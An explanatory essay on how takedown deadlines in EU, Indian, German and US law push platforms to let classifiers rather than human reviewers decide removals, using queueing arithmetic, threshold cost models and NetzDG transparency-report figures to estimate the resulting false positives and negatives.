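# How Takedown Deadlines Shift Decisions from Human Reviewers to Classifiers, and What Errors Follow

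## What is a takedown deadline, and who decides within it?

A takedown deadline is a legal time limit for an online platform to remove material or block access to it. The clock starts at an event named in the law, such as when the platform receives an official order or a complaint from the person shown in a photograph. Platforms have one hour to act on terrorist material in the European Union and 48 hours to act on intimate images published without consent in the United States. Governments set such limits because posts spread quickly. When India cut its main limit from 36 hours to three in February 2026, Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that the change followed complaints that the older limits were too slow to stop material going viral.

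Large platforms use both staff and software to decide what to remove, and a short deadline leaves the staff less time. People disagree about whether the deadline is worth that loss of time. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, note that some critics found the German, Austrian and French deadline laws too weak, while others saw them as a threat to free expression.

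### From upload to appeal

Before anyone else sees an uploaded video, software may check it by hash matching, which means computing a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and looking it up in a list of fingerprints of known material. A match means that the video is a copy of something on the list, so if a person judged the original, the software is applying that person's decision again. The software does not take context into account, and a propaganda clip can have the same fingerprint when it is posted under a caption condemning it.

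If nothing matches, the video may go to a classifier, which is software that scores how likely an item is to break a rule. The company sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts on an item. Many systems use two thresholds. The software immediately removes a video that scores above the higher one, and sends a video that scores between the two to a human reviewer. The people who set the thresholds therefore help decide what happens to the video, though they never see it.

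Most uploads pass and go online. A video may come to the platform's attention later, through another automated scan or an outside complaint. A notice is a report from a user, rights holder or victim who wants the material removed. A removal order is a binding demand from a public authority. Truong and colleagues point out that delay accumulates at this stage, first before anyone notices the material and then while the platform checks it against its own standards and national law.

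The video now waits in a queue, often ordered by software. The wait depends on review capacity, which is the number of items reviewers can properly assess in a given time. A reviewer who reaches the video can leave it up, remove it everywhere or block it in one country. If no reviewer reaches it before the deadline, the company follows a fallback rule and either removes the video unreviewed or leaves it up and risks a penalty. A person chose that rule too, but in advance and for all such items.

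Users can sometimes contest a removal, but this is hard to do if they never learn that it was ordered. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms in the EU must send the uploader a statement of reasons citing either a law or the platform's own terms. The uploader can then contest the decision. Indian rules do not require anyone to tell users about a takedown order, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), although a High Court has now held that notifying them is essential to natural justice.

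### What starts the clock

The event that starts a takedown deadline matters at least as much as the number of hours allowed, because it determines whether anyone has judged the material before the platform has to act.

A takedown deadline can start with an authority's order. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, a national authority sends the platform an order giving the exact web address of the material, the category of terrorist content it falls into and the reasons for the order. The platform has one hour from receipt to take the material down. An official has already done the legal assessment, so the platform mostly just carries out the order. It can hold off if the order contains manifest errors or too little information, or if compliance is technically impossible, and the hour then starts only once the obstacle is gone. If the order comes from another member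 state, the platform or the uploader can ask the authority in the platform's home country to check it, but that authority has 72 hours to answer, and the material stays down in the meantime.

India's three-hour deadline works in a similar way. It runs from a court order or a reasoned demand by an authorised senior officer. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers from the Indian IT ministry, gives the example of a demand received at 11:00 and due at 14:00. The official may be wrong, but a platform that automates the handling of orders gives up little judgement of its own, because the law had left it little. That changes once software starts looking for other material to which the order might apply. Since February 2026, India has required large platforms to block identical copies automatically, as Sinha (2026) describes in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns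 to Court*.

Authorities also send referrals, which, unlike orders, are non-binding requests. A unit at Europol, the EU's police agency, flags suspected terrorist material for companies to review themselves, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The one-hour deadline does not apply to referrals, and the platform decides under its own terms whether to remove the material.

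When a platform receives a private notice, only the person who wants the material removed has judged it. Germany's *Network Enforcement Act* (NetzDG, 2017) required large social networks to check whether reported material was unlawful and to remove anything "manifestly unlawful" within 24 hours of the complaint. For harder cases the limit was seven days, though The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, stresses that this applied only "in general". To know which limit applied, a platform first had to make a legal judgement about how obvious the illegality was.

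The American rule requires a different kind of judgement. Under Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies where the image is and states a good-faith belief that it was published without the person's consent. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. A reviewer can usually see whether an image is intimate, but the image seldom shows whether the person consented to its publication, so the reviewer relies heavily on the requester's word.

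The EU's general law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), also relies on notices but sets no number of hours. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and disclose any use of automated means in doing so. What this standard requires in practice is unsettled enough to be the subject of a legal article, *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)*.

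Finally, a deadline could run from upload, before anyone has complained or any official has looked at the post. None of the main laws sets a deadline in hours from upload, but some duties apply before publication, which amounts to a time limit of zero. Large social networks in India must ask users whether a post is AI-generated and verify the answer by technical means before the post appears. It is hard to see how human reviewers could verify the answer for every post on a large network.

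| Law | What starts the clock | Limit | Who has already judged the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Removal order from a national authority | 1 hour | The authority |
| India's IT rules, as amended in 2026 | Court order or reasoned official demand | 3 hours | The court or official |
| Germany's NetzDG (former law) | Complaint | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise 7 days in general | Only the complainant |
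| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Valid request from the person depicted | 48 hours | Only the requester |
| EU Digital Services Act | Notice | No fixed number of hours | Only the sender of the notice |

Statistics on platforms' speed also depend on which event starts the clock. Platforms' own reports typically give the time from notice to action. Truong and colleagues instead measured the time from publication to removal for material that five platforms had declared illegal in 2024, and found delays of days to weeks, and occasionally a year. Both kinds of figure can be correct, because a platform can answer every complaint within 24 hours and still have hosted a video for months before anyone complained.

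### Counting the errors

A removal system makes a false positive when it takes down an item that broke no rule, and a false negative when it leaves up one that broke a rule. Many false positives together are called over-removal. The expected number of each error depends on the classifier, the threshold and the base rate, which is the share of examined items that break the rule. The company doesn't control the base rate.

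An invented example shows why the base rate matters so much. Software examines 100,000 comments, of which 500 break a rule, so the base rate is 0.5%. It catches 90% of the offending comments and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Breaks the rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 450 | 995 (false positives) | 1,445 |
| Left up | 50 (false negatives) | 98,505 | 98,555 |
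| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking comments that the classifier removed, which is 450 of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed comments that did break the rule, which is 450 of 1,445, or about 31%. The classifier is right about 99 in 100 harmless comments, but it still removes more than two harmless comments for every offending one because there are so many more harmless comments.

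For illegal material, the real base rate may be even lower. Truong and colleagues estimated it from comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023. They multiplied the share of comments that disappeared by the share of those that were illegal, which gave values between 0.00002 and 0.009. These estimates are rough because the method counts comments that users deleted themselves as platform removals and misses illegal comments that stayed up. At the bottom of that range, the classifier in the example would remove about two illegal comments and about 1,000 lawful ones for every 100,000 comments, a precision of roughly 0.2%.

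A company can raise the threshold, so that the software removes fewer harmless comments but misses more offending ones. It can also send the comments the classifier is unsure about to reviewers. This takes reviewers' time, but it is the main way to reduce both kinds of error with the same classifier. Items that people have reported are probably easier to classify, because users tend to report things that look bad. The base rate of offending content among them should be higher, so the same software should be more precise.

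A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. In the example, the software decided 98,955 of 100,000 comments correctly, so its accuracy was 99%, but its precision was only 31%. Software that removed nothing would have been 99.5% accurate. Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain because someone has to search the content that stayed up for violations.

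### Unlawful, or only against the platform's rules

In practice, the rule that a removal enforces is nearly always in the company's terms of service rather than a statute. Platforms must record which of the two they relied on for every removal in the EU, and Truong and colleagues report that more than 99% of the records cite terms and conditions. They add that this may understate how much of the material was illegal, because a platform that can remove a post under its own terms does not need to assess its legality. They count about 513,000 removals in 2024 that the five platforms expressly labelled as illegal content, and YouTube accounted for some 408,000 of those.

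Platforms' terms forbid plenty of lawful speech, so removing a lawful comment may be correct under the terms and a false positive only by the standard of the law. In the comment data that Truong and colleagues used, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal, depending on the country and platform. Those percentages can't be used to measure over-removal without knowing how many of the legal comments broke the platform's terms and how many their own authors had deleted.

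The overlap between the law and a platform's terms makes the effect of a deadline harder to find. A complaint may allege a crime and start a legal clock, but if the platform then removes the post for breaching its terms, the record doesn't show the law's role. The overlap also weakens the remedy for an invalid order. If an authority in the platform's home country strikes down a cross-border order under the EU's terrorist content regulation, the platform must restore the material, but can then remove it again under its own terms.

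### What a deadline can change

It is tempting to ask simply whether deadlines cause automation. That question runs together several effects which can occur separately.

A deadline can change who decides, because a company that cannot get through its queue in time may let software remove items it would otherwise have sent to a person. Some officials seem to expect something like this. A senior official in India's IT ministry told Business Standard that technology companies "certainly have the technical means" to remove material faster. The EU regulation, by contrast, expressly imposes no duty to use automated tools, so if its one-hour limit pushes platforms towards software, it does so indirectly.

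A deadline can also change how carefully a reviewer decides. The reviewer may watch a video for less time, or decide without asking a colleague who speaks the language, but the records would still show a human decision.

A deadline can also change the default decision. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, advises platforms that receive a valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act to remove the material unless it is clearly lawful. The advice follows from the statute, which protects a platform that removes an image in good faith even if the image turns out to be lawful. A company that followed this advice using only human reviewers would still remove more lawful images than before.

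For a small forum that receives one order a year, a deadline may change none of these things, provided someone is available to read the order in time. On a large platform, all of them may change together, so a rise in total removals after a new law doesn't show which change was responsible. A rise in automated removals isn't enough evidence either, because platforms also carry out own-initiative moderation, which means removing material their systems detect without any notice or order, and they may expand it for reasons unrelated to the law. To show that a deadline moved decisions to software, one would want to see software's share of decisions rise for the kind of material the deadline covers, but not for comparable material it doesn't cover.

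## Why would a shorter deadline move decisions to software?

A shorter deadline reduces how long a notice can wait for review, without changing the number of notices or reviewers. This may hardly matter on ordinary days, when notices don't wait long anyway. But when reviewers can't reach every notice in time, the company applies its fallback rule to the rest. If the fallback is a classifier, someone has to choose its threshold, and the penalties in the law affect that choice. The following example uses an invented platform and illustrative numbers. Real companies' figures could be very different.

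### An ordinary day

The platform receives 100 notices an hour, and each reviewer can handle ten an hour. Ten reviewers would only just match the arrivals. Notices come at random rather than one every 36 seconds, so ten reviewers would fall further behind over time, and the company therefore employs eleven.

Call centres have the same staffing problem, and their standard tool is a queueing model called Erlang C, or M/M/c. Robbins, in *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers*, gives the formulas. Let λ be the number of notices arriving per hour, μ the number that one reviewer handles per hour, N the number of reviewers, and R = λ/μ the workload. The probability that a new notice finds every reviewer busy is

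P(wait > 0) = B / (A + B)

where A is the sum of R^m / m! for m from 0 to N − 1, and B = (R^N / N!) × N / (N − R). The probability that the notice waits longer than T hours for a reviewer is

P(wait > T) = P(wait > 0) × e^(−(Nμ − λ)T)

Here R is 10 and N is 11, so P(wait > 0) is about 0.68, meaning that about two notices in three have to wait. But the team can handle 110 notices an hour and receives only 100, so the average wait is about four minutes, and the chance of waiting more than an hour is 0.68 × e^(−10), or about 0.003%. A one-hour deadline would make practically no difference on a day like this.

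The formula makes the company's position look somewhat better than it is. It assumes that the average arrival rate is known and that all reviewers work equally fast, and Robbins considers both assumptions questionable. In four months of forecasts for eleven call-centre projects, the average error exceeded 10% in eight projects and 25% in four. If the invented platform received 10% more notices than it had forecast, it would have no slack left.

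Waiting times also rise steeply as slack disappears. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a simulator that Facebook built for its review system. In one example, managers consider moving a queue to a team in Texas, which raises the share of time that reviewers are busy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The amount of work grows by only about 3%, but the average time to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. According to the paper, Facebook simulates its queues instead of using textbook formulas because its arrival rates change over time and its staffing doesn't always match them.

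### Three busy hours

Suppose arrivals rise to 500 an hour for three hours, perhaps after a terrorist attack, and then fall back to 100. The surge brings 1,500 notices. When it ends, the eleven reviewers have handled 330, and 1,170 are still waiting. If the team works in order of arrival, it finishes the last surge notice after 1,500 / 110 = 13.6 hours, which is 10.6 hours after that notice came in. The company meets every deadline under a 24-hour limit without hiring anyone.

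Under a one-hour limit, the last surge notice is due an hour after the surge ends, so the reviewers have four hours in all. Eleven people can review at most 11 × 10 × 4 = 440 notices. The other 1,060 go to the fallback rule. To review all 1,500, the company would need 1,500 / (10 × 4) = 37.5 reviewers, rounded up to 38.

The same arithmetic works for other limits. A limit of D hours gives the team 3 + D hours to get through the surge.

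| Time limit | Reviewers needed to reach every surge notice | Surge notices that 11 reviewers can reach | Left to the fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 38 | 440 | 1,060 |
| 3 hours | 25 | 660 | 840 |
| 6 hours | 17 | 990 | 510 |
| 12 hours | 11 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 11 | 1,500 | 0 |

In this example, cutting the limit from 24 hours to 12 changes nothing, while cutting it from 12 hours to one leaves most of the surge without human review. The effect of a deadline depends on how it compares with the longest backlog the company usually faces. It is therefore not proportional to the number of hours cut, and a law that reduces the limit from 48 hours to 24 may have no effect.

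Once arrivals are back to normal, the company's eleven reviewers clear only ten more notices an hour than come in. If they worked through the backlog in order, new notices would keep missing the one-hour limit for more than four days. A company that cares about the limit therefore has good reason to pull expiring notices out of the queue and let software handle them.

Real surges can be far larger. Mchangama (2021) recounts in *Rushing to Judgment* that Facebook removed the video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack 1.5 million times in 24 hours, and blocked 1.2 million of those copies at upload. Reviewing the remaining 300,000 at ten an hour would have taken 30,000 hours. Hash matching is well suited to finding copies of one video, but it helps much less with 1,500 notices about 1,500 different posts.

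A team can be overwhelmed without a rise in notices. Two reviewers on a night shift who face 100 notices an hour are as overloaded as eleven who face 550. A batch of removal orders has a similar effect because all the deadlines start running at the same time. If 300 orders arrived at once, they would occupy the team of eleven for nearly three hours, even if nothing else came in.

In April 2019, while the EU was still debating its one-hour rule, a French police unit sent false reports of terrorist propaganda to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. The reports covered at least 550 web addresses within about a week, including the main page for the library's book collection. The library's statement, as quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes reports that mostly arrived between midnight and 3am Pacific time, and the BBC's *Internet Archive denies hosting 'terrorist'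 content* adds that nobody was on duty at night. In *Official EU Agencies Falsely Report More Than 550 Archive.org URLs* (2019), the library concluded that a one-hour limit would force it to take reported pages down automatically and review them afterwards. This was a prediction by an opponent of the law, and the reports were referrals, which the final one-hour rule doesn't cover. Still, it is hard to see what an unstaffed office could do within an hour except remove pages automatically or leave them all up.

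Notices in rare languages can wait a long time even when the total number of notices is modest. Facebook sorts its review jobs into queues by attributes such as language, market and suspected violation, and reviewers may take only jobs that match their skills, according to Makhijani and colleagues. An idle English-speaking reviewer can't help with a queue in Amharic. Suppose the Amharic queue receives eight notices an hour and has one reviewer, who can handle ten an hour. This reviewer is busy 80% of the time, compared with 91% for each member of the team of eleven. But the waiting-time formula with N = 1 gives an 11% chance that a notice waits more than an hour, against 0.003% for the team. Notices that arrive after the reviewer goes home wait until morning.

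### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that the fallback rule is a classifier, and that it estimates the probability p that the reported material is unlawful. Write c_FP for what the company loses by removing a lawful item, and c_FN for what it loses by leaving an unlawful one up. Removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the item is lawful. Leaving the item up has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Removal is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to

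p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The software removes a post when the probability that it is unlawful exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the company. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) credits this standard result in decision theory to Elkan, who wrote *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and the software removes whatever is more likely unlawful than lawful. If leaving a violation up costs 50 times as much as removing something lawful, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The software then removes even posts that are 97% likely to be lawful, because removing them has a lower expected cost for the company than leaving them up.

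If 30% of the 1,060 notices that no reviewer reached are about unlawful material, 318 items are unlawful and 742 are lawful. At a balanced threshold, the classifier removes 75% of the unlawful items and 10% of the lawful ones. At a low threshold, those rates rise to 98% and 60%.

| Fallback for the 1,060 notices | False positives | False negatives | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false negative costs 50 |
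|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | 74 | 80 | about 150 | just over 4,000 |
| Low threshold | 445 | 6 | about 450 | roughly 750 |
| Remove everything | 742 | 0 | 742 | 742 |

The low threshold creates six times as many false positives as the balanced one, but at the 50-to-1 ratio it still saves the company more than 3,000 units of cost. The last row shows that the classifier is hardly worth running at that ratio, because removing every reported item costs about the same. About 2% of the 303 items the classifier would leave up are unlawful, which is right at the threshold, so the company gains almost nothing by keeping them.

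All of this assumes that a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance that a post is unlawful. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which a model's scores are wrong. When missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one third, so a patient with a 40% risk should be flagged for treatment. An overconfident model puts that risk at 23%, and the doctor sends the patient home. The same distortion would turn a 10% chance that a post is unlawful into a score of about 0.1%, so the software would leave the post up even at a threshold of 0.02. A company that lowers its threshold to be safe may therefore get less protection than it expects, unless it has checked how accurate its classifier's low scores are.

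Wrongly leaving a post up can cost a platform much more than wrongly removing one, for two reasons. The law may fine a platform for leaving something up but impose no penalty for taking too much down. Platforms also don't receive most of the benefit of what they host. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) presents a model, built with the economist Pengfei Zhang, in which a platform knows only the probability that a post is harmful and can take it down, leave it up or pay to find out. For example, a post might earn the platform one cent, be worth ten cents to the public as a whole, and have a 5% chance of doing one dollar's worth of harm. The expected harm is five cents, so a platform that must pay for the harm removes the post, although the public would on balance be better off with it online.

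If the platform could tell harmful posts from harmless ones at no cost, it would have no reason to remove the harmless ones that earn it money. Nor would a platform that collected the full ten cents. So the argument requires both uncertainty and benefits the platform doesn't capture, which both seem common on social media.

A copyright proposal published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would change both the costs platforms face and the notices they receive. The loss a platform expects from hosting infringing material would reflect the content's value to users and creators as well as the harm to the copyright holder. Copyright holders would also pay a penalty when a court upholds a platform's refusal to remove something. In the example, this penalty would discourage unfounded notices, shortening the queue and raising the share of notices that justify removal.

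### Is it the deadline or the penalty?

Critics of takedown laws usually object to both the short deadlines and the penalties. Mchangama quotes David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who warned that the short deadlines in Germany's NetzDG, "coupled with" its severe penalties, could lead networks to delete legitimate expression as a precaution. France's Constitutional Council raised similar concerns in 2020 when it struck down the removal deadlines in the Avia law, a statute on online hate speech. It said platforms might have very little time to assess numerous unfounded notices and also risked criminal penalties.

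Because the platform is invented, we can change one thing at a time. We keep the eleven reviewers and assume that the company uses a classifier for whatever they don't have time to review.

| | Both errors cost the company the same | Leaving a violation up costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour limit | People decide all 1,500 notices | People decide all 1,500 notices, but remove more of the doubtful items |
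| 1-hour limit | Software decides 1,060, with about 74 false positives and 80 false negatives | Software decides 1,060, with about 445 false positives and 6 false negatives |

Moving down a column changes the deadline and therefore who decides, while moving across a row changes the penalty and therefore how either humans or software resolve doubtful cases. The two aren't fully independent, since a deadline can't be enforced without a penalty. But legislators can vary the hours and the fines separately. A fine for wrongful removal, for example, would raise the threshold for removing content, but the software would still decide all 1,060 notices.

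Penalties can also affect how much human review a company wants to buy. The threshold rule forces a verdict on every item, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out about traditional methods of this type. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out what happens when the software can instead pass a case to a person at a fixed cost, which can be called c_R. If the reviewer never errs, paying for review is the cheapest option when

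c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP

Many moderation systems use the ends of this band as their two thresholds, and software decides everything outside it. If either error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1, people review everything with a p between 0.1 and 0.9.

A tight deadline narrows the band of items that people review. During a surge, a review costs the company more than six minutes of wages, because another notice runs out of time while the reviewer reads the first. If this raises the cost of a review to 0.4, people see only items between 0.4 and 0.6. If the cost reaches 0.5, software decides everything.

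A heavier fine for missed violations has the opposite effect. If c_FN rises from 1 to 50 and the cost of a review returns to 0.1, the band widens to span 0.002 to 0.9. The company then wants people to check thousands of items that it would previously have left up without review. If reviewers are available, heavier fines alone should therefore increase demand for them, so the common claim that heavy fines push platforms towards automation is incomplete.

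The 50-to-1 ratio can also arise if the company still loses 1 from a missed violation but only 0.02 from removing a lawful post, because the author has no remedy and few people notice. The threshold for removal is again about 0.02, but review is never worthwhile, since it costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of at most 0.02. The company would therefore automate removals under any deadline. Its loss from a wrongful removal may matter more for predicting automation than the size of the fine.

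The assumption that reviewers never err is generous, especially for speech offences. Mchangama reports that German authorities took an average of 679 days to decide hate speech cases, and Austrian authorities 1,274. Much of that time goes on procedure and waiting for a court date, but the figures still suggest that six minutes will often leave a reviewer unsure, and an unsure reviewer is worth less to the company than the formula implies.

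Published models of moderation support the link between long queues and software decisions, though they leave out legal deadlines. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. They show that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time when arrivals and staffing fluctuate. Their alternative sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from letting software decide exceeds the delay that one more case would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so fewer posts go to reviewers as the queue grows. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, let a company choose its staffing and automatic filtering together, weighing hiring costs against congestion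 and filtering errors.

In both models, the harm from delay builds up over time. Under a one-hour legal deadline, though, a company faces no fine for removing content after 59 minutes but may face one after 61. That should make companies more willing to hand a case to software just before time runs out, and less concerned about speed earlier in the hour.

If deadlines drive automation, software's share of decisions should rise mainly when queues are long, such as at night, after major events and in languages with few reviewers. False positives and false negatives should both increase. If one-sided penalties are the cause, removals should rise at all hours, including removals by human reviewers, and false positives should rise while false negatives fall.

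### What else could the company do?

The company could hire more reviewers. A permanent team of 38 would be expensive and busy only about a quarter of the time on ordinary days. But the company might need the 27 extra reviewers for just four hours, and if it can call them in at short notice, the surge adds only 108 hours of work. That is plausible for a large company with offices in several time zones, but much less plausible for a queue in Amharic. A company with enough money could keep human review for everything under a one-hour limit, so shifting to software is partly a decision about money.

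Removing everything reported costs even less because it needs no classifier, but in the example it takes down 742 lawful items. The people who sent the notices effectively make these decisions, though the company's records might describe the removals as automated.

A company could also miss the deadline and accept the consequences. This makes sense if regulators punish only repeated failures, or if the expected fine is smaller than the cost of extra staff. In that case, the model predicts little automation, no matter how short the official deadline is.

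Small platforms may block users in the country concerned or stop accepting uploads rather than try to meet a shorter deadline. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, which is hard to justify for a forum that receives a handful of removal orders a year. Either response could remove plenty of lawful speech without increasing the number of automated decisions.

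A company might meet a shorter deadline by moving reviewers between queues, which would confuse researchers more than any other response. Makhijani and colleagues note that low-priority queues can be left without reviewers when the people who could work on them are also eligible for more urgent ones. Under a new one-hour limit, a company might assign its best reviewers to the notices that the law covers and let classifiers handle the spam and harassment those reviewers used to check. The deadline would then increase automation for material it doesn't cover. Researchers who compared covered and uncovered material would miss this, and might even conclude that the law had increased human review.

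## What happened under Germany's 24-hour rule?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect on 1 January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. Its deadlines of 24 hours and seven days applied to complaints about 22 existing speech offences, such as incitement to hatred and insult. The Act created no new offences.

The maximum fine was €50 million. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that a company's duty was to run a procedure that ensured timely removal. A company therefore risked a fine more for systematic failure than for one late decision, so a single missed post cost it far less than the maximum.

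The Act governed the largest platforms for less than six years. According to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*, YouTube stopped applying it on 25 August 2023 because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes precedence. These platforms moved from a fixed deadline to the DSA's general duty to act in good time.

### Which complaints counted

The 24-hour period began only when someone complained under the Act, and each company designed its own complaint form. YouTube and Twitter added the option to their existing menus for reporting posts. Facebook put its form on a separate page linked from its legal notices. According to Heldt, the form warned users that false statements could be punishable. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2018* (2018) lists 886 complaints in six months. YouTube received 214,827 in the same period, and Twitter received 264,818.

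In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for underreporting complaints, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that people often reported unlawful posts through the ordinary menu because the special form was hard to find.

Facebook later added a link to the form beside every post. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) records 77,671 complaints for the first half of that year. Even then, people sent an estimated 1,255,000 hate speech reports through the ordinary menu, of which about 178,000 led to deletions. Facebook checked these reports only against its own rules. The form's design therefore strongly affected how much material the legal deadline covered.

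### How much did they remove, and how fast?

The Act required networks with more than 100 complaints a year to publish half-yearly reports. The table below uses Facebook's and Google's reports, including Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report January 2023* (2023). Other figures come from Heldt; Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann; Raab's *Social networks publish their second transparency reports* (2019); and the campaign group HateAid. Most of the 2022 figures come from an industry study, Wagener and Cade's *Government Mandates to Remove Content Are Ineffective, Costly, and Anti-Competitive*.

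| Platform | Period | Complaints | Share leading to removal | Staff trained or assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Jan–Jun 2018 | 886 | 24.6% | about 65 |
| Facebook | Jan–Jun 2021 | 77,671 | 14.9% | 129 |
| Facebook | Jan–Jun 2022 | 170,233 | 13.4% | 186 |
| Facebook | Jul–Dec 2022 | 125,195 | 13.8% | 178 |
| Twitter | Jan–Jun 2018 | 264,818 | 10.8% | over 50 |
| Twitter | Jul–Dec 2018 | 256,462 | 9.0% | over 50 |
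| Twitter | Jan–Jun 2022 | 829,370 | 14.3% | 150 |
| Twitter | Jul–Dec 2022 | 947,994 | 16.2% | 150 |
| YouTube | Jul–Dec 2018 | 250,957 | 21.8% | 75 |
| YouTube | Jan–Jun 2022 | 282,858 | 17.9% | 77 |
| YouTube | Jul–Dec 2022 | 233,440 | 13.8% | 77 |
| YouTube | Jan–Jun 2023 | 193,131 | 16.0% | 77 |

When the companies removed something, they usually did so within 24 hours. Twitter met that limit for 97.9% of its removals in the first half of 2018. Facebook's share was 81% in early 2021 and 93% in late 2022. In the first half of 2023, YouTube met the limit for 88% of the items it judged unlawful.

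These figures look much better than the results of a German government test in early 2017, but they measure something different. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) reports that YouTube deleted 90% of criminal content within 24 hours in that test, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The test measured the share of criminal posts that companies removed in time, while the companies' figures give the share of removals made in time. A company that removed one post within an hour and wrongly rejected 99 other complaints would report that 100% of its removals were on time.

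Even if the improvement was real, the Act may not have caused it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had joined a voluntary EU code on hate speech in 2016, and its monitoring rounds measured how quickly companies assessed notices.

### Why the companies checked their own rules first

When Facebook received a complaint under the Act, a reviewer first compared the post with the company's Community Standards. If the post broke them, Facebook removed it worldwide. If it passed, Facebook assessed it under German criminal law and, if it was unlawful, blocked it only in Germany. Heldt found the same order at YouTube and Twitter in 2018. She suggests that companies preferred a decision that worked globally, and points out that legal review is more complex and therefore costs more.

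In the second half of 2022, Facebook removed 33,700 items under its own rules after complaints, and only 1,106 under the statute. It did not have to decide how many of the 33,700 were also crimes, so the smaller figure may greatly understate the law's role. Tworek and Leerssen conclude that the Act was mainly a "community guidelines enforcement law".

By 2023 YouTube was assessing complaints against both the Act and its own rules, so its figures give some idea of the overlap. It removed 30,870 items in the first half of that year and judged 7,000 of them unlawful. Only 1,203 were unlawful without also breaking YouTube's own rules. Counting just those would miss more than four-fifths of the unlawful items. Counting all removals, however, would include the items YouTube didn't consider unlawful under the Act, which made up over three-quarters of the total.

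Wagener and Cade cite the overlap as evidence that the Act achieved little. They wrote their study for the research centre of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and in it they argue against similar legislation in the United States. They credit the Act with only 5,138 of the roughly 423,000 removals that followed complaints on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022. Dividing estimated staff pay by the smaller number gives a cost of $1,741 to $5,116 per removal.

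That calculation assumes that the companies would have removed the other roughly 417,000 items anyway. They would probably have removed many of them, but perhaps later, and only if someone had reported them by another route or software had found them. The staffing figure is also doubtful, because the study gives a total of 441 people but the rows of its table add up to 405 or 413, depending on the half-year. The cost per removal is best treated as an upper estimate by an opponent of such laws.

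### Did software take over?

Facebook used people to review complaints under the Act, though these should have been among the first decisions to move to software if the 24-hour limit had pushed decisions that way. According to the company's January 2023 report, one reviewer in Berlin or Essen checked each complaint first. A contractor in Dublin or Austin then reviewed the posts that passed, aiming to block any that were manifestly illegal within 24 hours. Harder cases went to employees and then to in-house lawyers. By contrast, Facebook made most of its removals under the Community Standards automatically, using software that wasn't designed to detect breaches of German law.

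YouTube set up a dedicated team at a German contractor. In early 2023 the team had 61 reviewers, and separate quality reviewers rechecked about 30% of the previous week's decisions. Twitter disclosed less. Heldt found that the company's first report gave the size of its team but no details of any software supporting the reviewers.

Human reviewers could also manage the workload. Assuming 125 working days in half a year, YouTube's reviewers each had about 25 complaints a day in early 2023, and Twitter's staff had about 50 in late 2022. The hypothetical reviewer in the previous section could handle 80 in eight hours. These averages don't show busy days, and some of Twitter's 150 staff may not have been reviewers, but they suggest that large companies could afford enough human reviewers to meet a 24-hour limit.

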